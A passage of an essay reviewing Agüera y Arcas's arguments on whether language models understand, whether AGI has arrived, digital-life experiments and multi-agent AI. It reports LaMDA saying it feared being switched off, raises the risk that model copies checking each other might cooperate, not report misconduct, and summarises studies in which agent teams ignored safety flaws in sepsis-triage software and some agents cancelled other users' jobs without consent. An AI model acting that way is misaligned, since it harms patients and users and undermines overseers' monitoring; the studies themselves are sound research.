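Agüera y Arcas uses an argument about testing, as well as the conversations, to support his claim that statistics amount to understanding. Teachers find out whether pupils understand something by asking them new questions. If a model can answer such questions too, he argues, then no test could refute the claim that it only fakes understanding. In the *Daedalus* essay he proposes retiring the idea of "fake understanding" until somebody can distinguish it from real understanding.

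Agüera y Arcas also denies that a model needs a body to grasp a concept. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote vividly about colours she knew through language and association. He suggests that LaMDA has its own web of associations, also learned from other people's words. The comparison is limited because Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and afterwards she could still connect words to what she touched and smelled.

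His challenge was fair, and researchers have since found two ways to meet it. One is to alter the question, as Ullman did, and see whether the answer changes when it should. The other is to look inside the model. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how three models handle stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They found that a model labels each drink with its character and container, in order of appearance. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses the labels to find the right drink, and only then retrieves the word for it.

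To check this, they took the model's internal activity from one story, where the right answer was "tea", and inserted it while the model was processing a second story, where the right answer was "coffee". The model answered "beer", which was the first drink mentioned in the second story but the right answer to neither question. This is what it should do if the inserted activity carried only a pointer to the first drink mentioned, and it is hard to explain if the model was only repeating familiar phrases. The experiments used simple stories that the model already got right, so they don't measure how often it goes wrong, but they show that real and fake understanding can differ in ways we can test. By that standard, there is a good case that later models understand, but no one properly made that case for LaMDA.

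Agüera y Arcas said that personhood, or when an "it" becomes a "who", has no objective answer because we know another being's inner state only through interaction. He expected many people to start treating neural networks as a "who" very soon. He didn't conclude that anyone owed language models rights, or even the care we give a dog or a cat.

### What a selected conversation can show

In *Can Machines Learn How to Behave?*, an essay from the summer of 2022 that he presented in a talk that September, Agüera y Arcas argued that people could teach a model values by stating them in ordinary language and then testing whether it followed them. His example was a Turkish sentence about a nurse with a hand in a coat pocket. Turkish doesn't mark gender, but LaMDA used "her" in its translation, even after he had told it not to make assumptions about the gender of any profession. When he pointed out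 the mistake, it wrote "his/her". Fixing the same fault by older methods had taken Google's translation team a great deal of work, so a plain instruction was an attractive alternative. Companies now rely heavily on written principles to train their models, but a model can understand a rule without reliably following it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna were so unconvinced that they began their podcast on AI hype with three episodes on the essay, starting with *Can Machines Learn To Behave?* (2023).

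Agüera y Arcas told the audience that he had needed several attempts to get a satisfactory exchange about the nurse. The main difficulty with published conversations is that they show a model can produce a certain answer at least once, but not how often it does so. A single success was still informative in 2021, when many people would have doubted it was possible. Even an unedited LaMDA transcript was a selection, because the system generated about twenty candidate replies each time and showed only the top-ranked one. Agüera y Arcas acknowledged the weaknesses in a *Daedalus* endnote, where he called the exchanges anecdotal, though not atypical, and said that some replies were nonsensical.

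Critics could also select their examples. In *The Economist*'s companion piece, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the cognitive scientist asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and the answer was 18 hours and 33 minutes. GPT-3 also generated the statement that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called it "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were no concepts behind the words.

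Hofstadter asked GPT-3 nonsense questions without telling it that it could reject them. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* used a prompt that allowed the model to reply "Yo be real". The model then gave that reply to questions such as when the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa was built, but also to a sensible question about the size of a house. So GPT-3 had some ability to recognise nonsense, which Hofstadter's questions had not shown, but it wasn't very reliable.

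### Blake Lemoine

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, drew a much bolder conclusion from similar conversations. He began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 to check whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. In June 2022, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reported in *The Washington Post* that he had come to believe it was sentient. LaMDA had told him it was afraid of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death". Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, Google's head of responsible innovation, investigated and dismissed the claim. Google put Lemoine on leave for breaching confidentiality, and *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) reported in July that the company had fired him.

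Tiku tested LaMDA by asking whether it thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had assumed she wanted it to be a robot. His explanation weakens his case, because if LaMDA tells people what they seem to want to hear, its confession to him isn't good evidence of fear. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, found the transcript astonishing but didn't believe that LaMDA was sentient. In *Alright, so here are my comments…* (2022), he imagined that an expert from 1990 who read the transcript might well conclude that AGI had arrived, but would also ask "can I run my own tests?"

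Agüera y Arcas and Lemoine were both impressed by how LaMDA talked. Lemoine took its talk as evidence of feelings, saying "I know a person when I talk to it", while Agüera y Arcas took it only as evidence of understanding. In the longer Medium version of his first essay, he had written that a language model could tell the truth about its own experience only if it had any, "which, today, it does not".

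That is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere in the same essay that the question of a model's inner life is unanswerable. If it is unanswerable, he couldn't know that LaMDA had no experience, and Google couldn't have had the "lots of evidence against" its sentience that a spokesman said it had. The more defensible reply to Lemoine was that Google had trained LaMDA to produce this kind of statement, so the statement was no evidence either way. *The Economist* had also published Agüera y Arcas on "strides towards consciousness" two days before the *Post*'s story, which can't have helped readers distinguish the two positions.

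### "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here"

By October 2023 anyone could talk to a chatbot, and Agüera y Arcas no longer relied on private conversations. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued from the range of what ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude could do. The models were general in five ways:

- **Topics:** they had learned from text on almost anything people discuss online.
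- **Tasks:** they could answer questions, summarise, translate, write stories and call on other software.
- **Modalities:** many handled images as well as text, and some handled sound, video or robot sensors.
- **Languages:** they could converse in dozens of them, and translate between pairs for which they had seen no example translations.
- **Instructability:** they could learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt.

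They considered the last the most important. Engineers built earlier systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for tasks chosen in advance, but a user could give a language model a task its designers had never thought of.

They compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run programs with loops and conditional steps. Later machines improved on it without adding a more important kind of generality. In the same way, they argued, people would later regard the 2023 models as the first AGI, despite their flaws.

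The analogy assumes what they needed to show. Generality in computing has a precise meaning, because mathematicians can prove that a machine with certain basic operations can run any program, given enough memory and time. Nobody has a theorem like that for intelligence. ENIAC's faults were also of a different kind. Its vacuum tubes kept burning out, whereas language models can produce plausible but false answers.

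Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave four reasons why most commentators wouldn't say that AGI had arrived: healthy scepticism about the tests, commitment to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. They took the first seriously, because a model can be trained narrowly for an exam, so passing the bar exam doesn't make it a lawyer, and because fluent prose makes any speaker seem cleverer. The other three explain why people might resist the conclusion, but don't show that they are wrong to. The list also leaves out the simplest reason, that the models of 2023 often failed at things an ordinary office worker could do.

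They also wanted to separate intelligence from consciousness. They argued that consciousness shouldn't figure in the definition of AGI, because no finding about it would change how well a model performs a task. Asking a model whether it is conscious works like a Rorschach test, because believers accept a yes, sceptics call it parroting, and the answer depends on how the model's makers tuned it. Agüera y Arcas had opened his conversations with LaMDA with almost the same question, so separating the two made his argument clearer.

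### Facts and words

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied within about a week with *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). They disputed the essay's claim that models could "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that humans can do, that can be posed in words, and that has a measurable result. Five-digit multiplication meets all three conditions, but the models of the time couldn't do it reliably. They also couldn't consistently follow the rules of chess or write a biography without making things up.

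This part of the dispute was about facts, and Marcus and Davis were right in October 2023. Their examples are now outdated. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had written in the present tense about the models that existed then, so the abilities of later models don't make their claim true.

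A second factual question was whether the important inventions had already been made. Marcus and Davis thought that AGI was probably still a few paradigm shifts away, and that nobody can know which parts matter most until it is built. Progress since then partly supports both sides. Today's models are still large neural networks that begin by learning to predict text, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have expected, but much of the improvement in mathematics and programming came from using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length. The chatbots of 2023 weren't trained this way.

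The remaining disagreement was over the meaning of "AGI". Marcus and Davis wanted the term to include reliability, and they reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had helped to popularise it, agreed that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay had lowered the bar. A few weeks later Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI* (2023), which rates generality and performance separately. An "emerging" general system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The paper rated ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as "Emerging AGI" and found no general system that was competent. Both sides could cite this rating, since it called the systems AGI but placed them only at the emerging level.

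Bender and Hanna rejected more than the threshold, and their podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) calls the essay "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". The episode's references include an earlier paper that both co-wrote, which argues that no finite set of tests can stand for general ability, because somebody has to choose the tests and the choice is always partial. In 2022, Bender had told Tiku, about machines that generate words, that "we haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them". Her objection can hold whatever the test scores are, so it is hard to answer or support with new evidence.

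Some of Agüera y Arcas's later claims are more cautious and others less. In *AI Is Evolving*, a Noema article, he and James Manyika write only that AGI "may already be here", and complain that "we just keep shifting the goalposts", which his critics had accused him of doing. In his 2025 book, however, he writes that "a real AI" "seemingly" arrived with LaMDA in 2021. The test he co-authored gives little support for the 2021 date.

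### The claim in 2026

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, also concluded in *Nature* that AI had reached human-level general intelligence. They argued that the standard shouldn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual has either. They had better evidence than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig because the models had improved so much. In September people were making the same claim about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

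Better models can settle the factual disputes one by one, as they did with multiplication, but not the dispute over what "general intelligence" should mean. Someone who thinks that a general intelligence must learn a job over months, as a new employee does, can reasonably withhold the term from a model that can't, however many exams it passes. It is usually more informative to say which tasks a model does, how well, and how often it fails. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly agreed, since they wrote that general intelligence needs a "multidimensional scorecard" rather than a yes or no, although they answered yes in their title.

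### Is it consistent with the July essay?

The July and October essays are, strictly speaking, compatible. AGI, as the October essay defines it, requires only competence at a wide range of tasks, which falls well short of the July essay's superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call superintelligence "a whole other project". Someone can therefore believe that AGI has arrived and that superintelligence is a long way off.

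The two essays are in tension. In October Agüera y Arcas held that intelligence is continuous and that "more is more". If so, companies could reach superintelligence by continuing the work they are already doing. He and Norvig also thought that models able to plan and carry out an entire online business were "likely imminent", whereas Richards, Agüera y Arcas's co-author in July, expected such agents to come late. It is some comfort that abilities that grow gradually give more warning than abilities that appear overnight. But gradual growth can still be fast, and the July essay's case for waiting depended on there being plenty of time.

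## Experiments on digital life and cooperating agents

"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" (2023) based its case for mutualism on plants and animals. Within a year, Agüera y Arcas could also cite computer experiments that his Paradigms of Intelligence team at Google had run on large populations of tiny programs. He concluded that life becomes more complex because simpler things merge and cooperate, and he has since said much the same about intelligence, including AI.

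### Self-copying programs from random code

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues usually started with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their main experiments used a modified Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language from the 1990s. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, such as "move left", "add one" or "copy this byte over there", and the computer skips the rest. Instructions and data share the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself.

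In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random and joins each pair end to end. It runs the resulting 128-byte string for a limited number of steps, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the population, which the team calls the soup. Nothing in the set-up rewards a program for copying itself. At first, little happens except that an occasional byte changes. Then, in some runs, a program appears that copies itself over the string it is joined to. Its copies do the same and soon fill the soup.

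The team detected these takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, since thousands of near-identical programs compress far better than random bytes, which hardly compress. Self-copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs.

Self-copiers were rarely present from the start. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 epochs, compared with 22% of runs when the team planted a working self-copier in the soup. Random mutation didn't explain the takeovers either, because they were about as common with mutation switched off. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most self-copiers arose from programs rewriting themselves and each other.

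The result depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, self-copying programs took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. The team never saw this happen in SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ self-copier they could write by hand took 60 bytes. None arose in a variant of the language either, though it allows a self-copier of 25 bytes. So how easily life arises from chemistry may depend on how short the simplest self-copying molecule is. Agüera y Arcas is optimistic about this. In a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he pointed to the recent discovery of a fairly short RNA sequence that can replicate itself.

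### Merging as the engine of evolution

Symbiogenesis is the merging of simpler organisms into a new, more complex one. The standard example is the mitochondrion, which supplies our cells with energy and descends from a bacterium that came to live inside another cell. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued for this origin in the 1960s against much resistance, and it is now in the textbooks.

Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that the usual account of evolution, random mutation followed by selection, doesn't explain why life has become more complex over time, because random changes have no direction. He argues that symbiogenesis, in which separate things merge into a larger whole, does have a direction, because the parts must exist first. His examples are multicellular bodies, ant colonies and human culture. He also sees merging as close to cooperation, because two replicators that help each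 other can come to depend on each other completely. He considers symbiogenesis the main driver of evolution, and accepts that only a minority of biologists agree.

The abstract of a June 2025 talk, in Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), presented the experiments as evidence for this. It stated that digital life evolves through symbiogenesis rather than through the random mutation and selection usually presumed in Darwinian theory.

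His own team has since undercut that claim. In 2024 they could detect a self-copier only after it had taken over. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, uses a new test that runs a single program against fresh random strings for several generations and checks whether the program's bytes survive. With this test, the team could distinguish a self-copier's first appearance from its spread.

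On average, the soup went through 5 million programs before the first self-copier appeared. Drawing programs entirely at random took 29 million. But when the team gave each byte a 50% chance of being an instruction, random drawing took only 450,000, and a small adjustment to that mix cut the number to 94,000. Drawing whole new programs changes far more bytes than the soup does, so the team also tried mutating one byte in 200 at a time. This took 1.9 million programs with the adjusted mix, still fewer than the soup.

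The comparison is somewhat biased toward random mutation, because the team chose the mix knowing which bytes were instructions, while the soup had to reach a good mix on its own. With all byte values equally likely, the same slow mutation took 950 million programs. Still, the team's method was simple, a coin toss for each byte, and its mix did better than the one the soup arrived at.

Knierim and colleagues also tested merging directly. They defined a merger as the copying of a run of bytes that no program had copied together before, and cancelled any interaction that stacked mergers on earlier mergers beyond a set limit. Self-copiers still appeared, though somewhat later under tight limits, but they no longer took over the soup. The team still believes that recombining genetic material is powerful in biology, but doesn't currently consider the soup a good model of that recombination.

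Agüera y Arcas had already told the Poggio Lab that the complexity in these experiments was no greater than random selection could produce. In the same interview he said, "It doesn't look like life is driven by random mutations at all". The soup doesn't support that claim, so the case for it now has to come from biology, for example from bacteria that swap genes and the many repeated sequences in our DNA.

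### Agents that predict themselves

Agüera y Arcas argues that merging leads to intelligence through prediction. According to a summary of his 2025 book for a Harvard event, he holds that computational partners in a symbiosis "must model each other". The book treats intelligence as the ability to predict, including the effects of one's own actions, and by that definition even bacteria have some. The definition is so broad that he sees a principled case for dating artificial general intelligence to the 1940s, as he writes in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Antikythera's online edition.

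*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) works out some of the mathematics of agents that do this. Its 13 authors include Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, who had signed the extinction statement. They also include Richards and Lajoie, two of Agüera y Arcas's three co-authors from 2023, who list both Google and Mila among their affiliations. The third, Sridhar, is not an author.

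The standard theory of reinforcement learning treats an agent as separate from the world it acts on. This works badly when other agents in the world are also learning and trying to predict the first agent. An embedded agent treats itself as part of the world, so it predicts its own next action as well as what it will observe. It can then use its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose.

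The clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. Suppose, with points made up for illustration, that each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other copy does, so classical game theory recommends it, and both end up with 1. An embedded agent asks what it should expect to get given its own choice. If the other copy makes the same choice with probability *p*, the expected scores are:

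Cooperate: 3*p*

Defect: *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Exact copies always match, so both cooperate and each get 3. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which many philosophers reject because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents eventually settle into behaviour that is nearly optimal according to each agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the agents are. The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent's initial hypotheses must include the correct description of the whole universe, itself included. This is hard to arrange when the universe contains other, equally complicated agents. Meulemans and colleagues construct ideal agents that meet the condition, but no real computer could run them exactly.

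This makes cooperation possible where classical agents would defect, but doesn't guarantee it. In the example above, two agents that match only 60% of the time should still defect. The argument is strongest for copies of the same model and much weaker for a model and a person, so it supports cooperation among AIs more than cooperation between AIs and people. Cooperation among AIs could even be a problem when a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, because the company wants the checker to report misconduct, not to conclude that it should cooperate with the other copy.

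### From merging to societies of agents

In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* (2025), Agüera y Arcas and Manyika applied the idea to AI. They described the history of life as a series of mergers, from molecules to cells and from cells to bodies, and argued that intelligence also grows through cooperation and division of labour. They thought building AI out of many agents could cut computing costs, make AI more varied and "reframe AI safety debates". In September 2025, Agüera y Arcas told a Harvard audience that cooperation was the key to increasing complexity, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025).

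By March 2026, Evans and colleagues were writing that the intelligence explosion "is already here", partly in groups of AI agents that divide and collaborate. They thought the remaining question was whether people would build the social infrastructure to go with it. In September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) added in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, that AGI itself may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more together than any one model. They wrote that people must learn to "orchestrate, govern, and live within" such networks.

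In *Agent networks*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) quotes the essay's claim that this collective intelligence lies in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect the agents. He agrees that people, AIs or mixed groups can fill the same role, but insists that a named person must own the whole system. Otherwise, he argues, nobody is accountable when a network that keeps rearranging itself does something its owners never intended.

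There is decent evidence that groups of agents can be more capable than single agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that OpenAI used many agents for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It also cites work by Shen and colleagues on simulated consulting and software firms, where teams of agents were more effective but less aligned than single agents.

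### What happens to the smaller partner

Cooperation among the parts of an AI system doesn't necessarily benefit the people outside it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group there that explored symbiogenesis as an alternative to stories in which AI either dominates or serves people. But when organisms merge, one can still dominate the other. Mitochondria, for example, have lost most of their genes to the cell nucleus and can no longer live on their own.

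This example also fits Agüera y Arcas's own framework. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he calls the emergence of AI a "major evolutionary transition", a term from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. One of their criteria is that things that could reproduce independently before the transition can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole after it. If the comparison with AI is apt, people should want to know which powers they would be giving up and whether they could take them back.

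The soup experiments are not especially reassuring about mergers either. A self-copier overwrites other programs it meets, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues label "food" in their equations. In a separate experiment with programs for the Z80, a real processor, several kinds of self-copier formed what they call "symbiotic ecosystems", but more efficient copiers usually replaced them. None of these programs has interests that an experimenter could check for harm, so the experiments can't show whether a merger would be good for people.

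### Teams that did worse than one agent

Language model agents are a better test, because their tasks can help or harm people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model with the same goals. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

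Nobody could do both. Of the 100 test patients 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which gives a minimum average of:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching a fatal illness. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps, though, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

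Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Each agent arguably followed its instructions sensibly by sticking to its own part of the code.

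Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Teams consistently returned to the single agent's level on the sepsis task only when the manager both wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code.

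Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people, which is closer to a society. Across 77 scenarios they compared one coordinator serving everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could talk to each other. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents competed to get fixes into a software release before a deadline. In a third, patients' agents had to book urgent appointments at a full clinic, and a booking counted only if the clinic also found a new time for the patient it displaced. The results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, were:

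| Setting | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | Above the coordinator, except in teams of 16 |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

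The failures differed by setting. With the shared budget, many agents never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Having a team leader rank the jobs by value largely fixed this. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents tended to book urgent patients for a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment. They did better when they couldn't message each other. They also improved when given a firm instruction to book urgent patients for the same day, along with advice to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. The personal assistants did better when the platform made each agent read the others' messages before committing to an order.

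These remedies are encouraging because they require few resources and some teams outperformed the coordinator. But people had to identify the problem in each setting and design a fix, so the results give little reason to expect good cooperation to emerge without supervision.

A group can also do well while one of its members is made worse off. In the budget experiment, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it.
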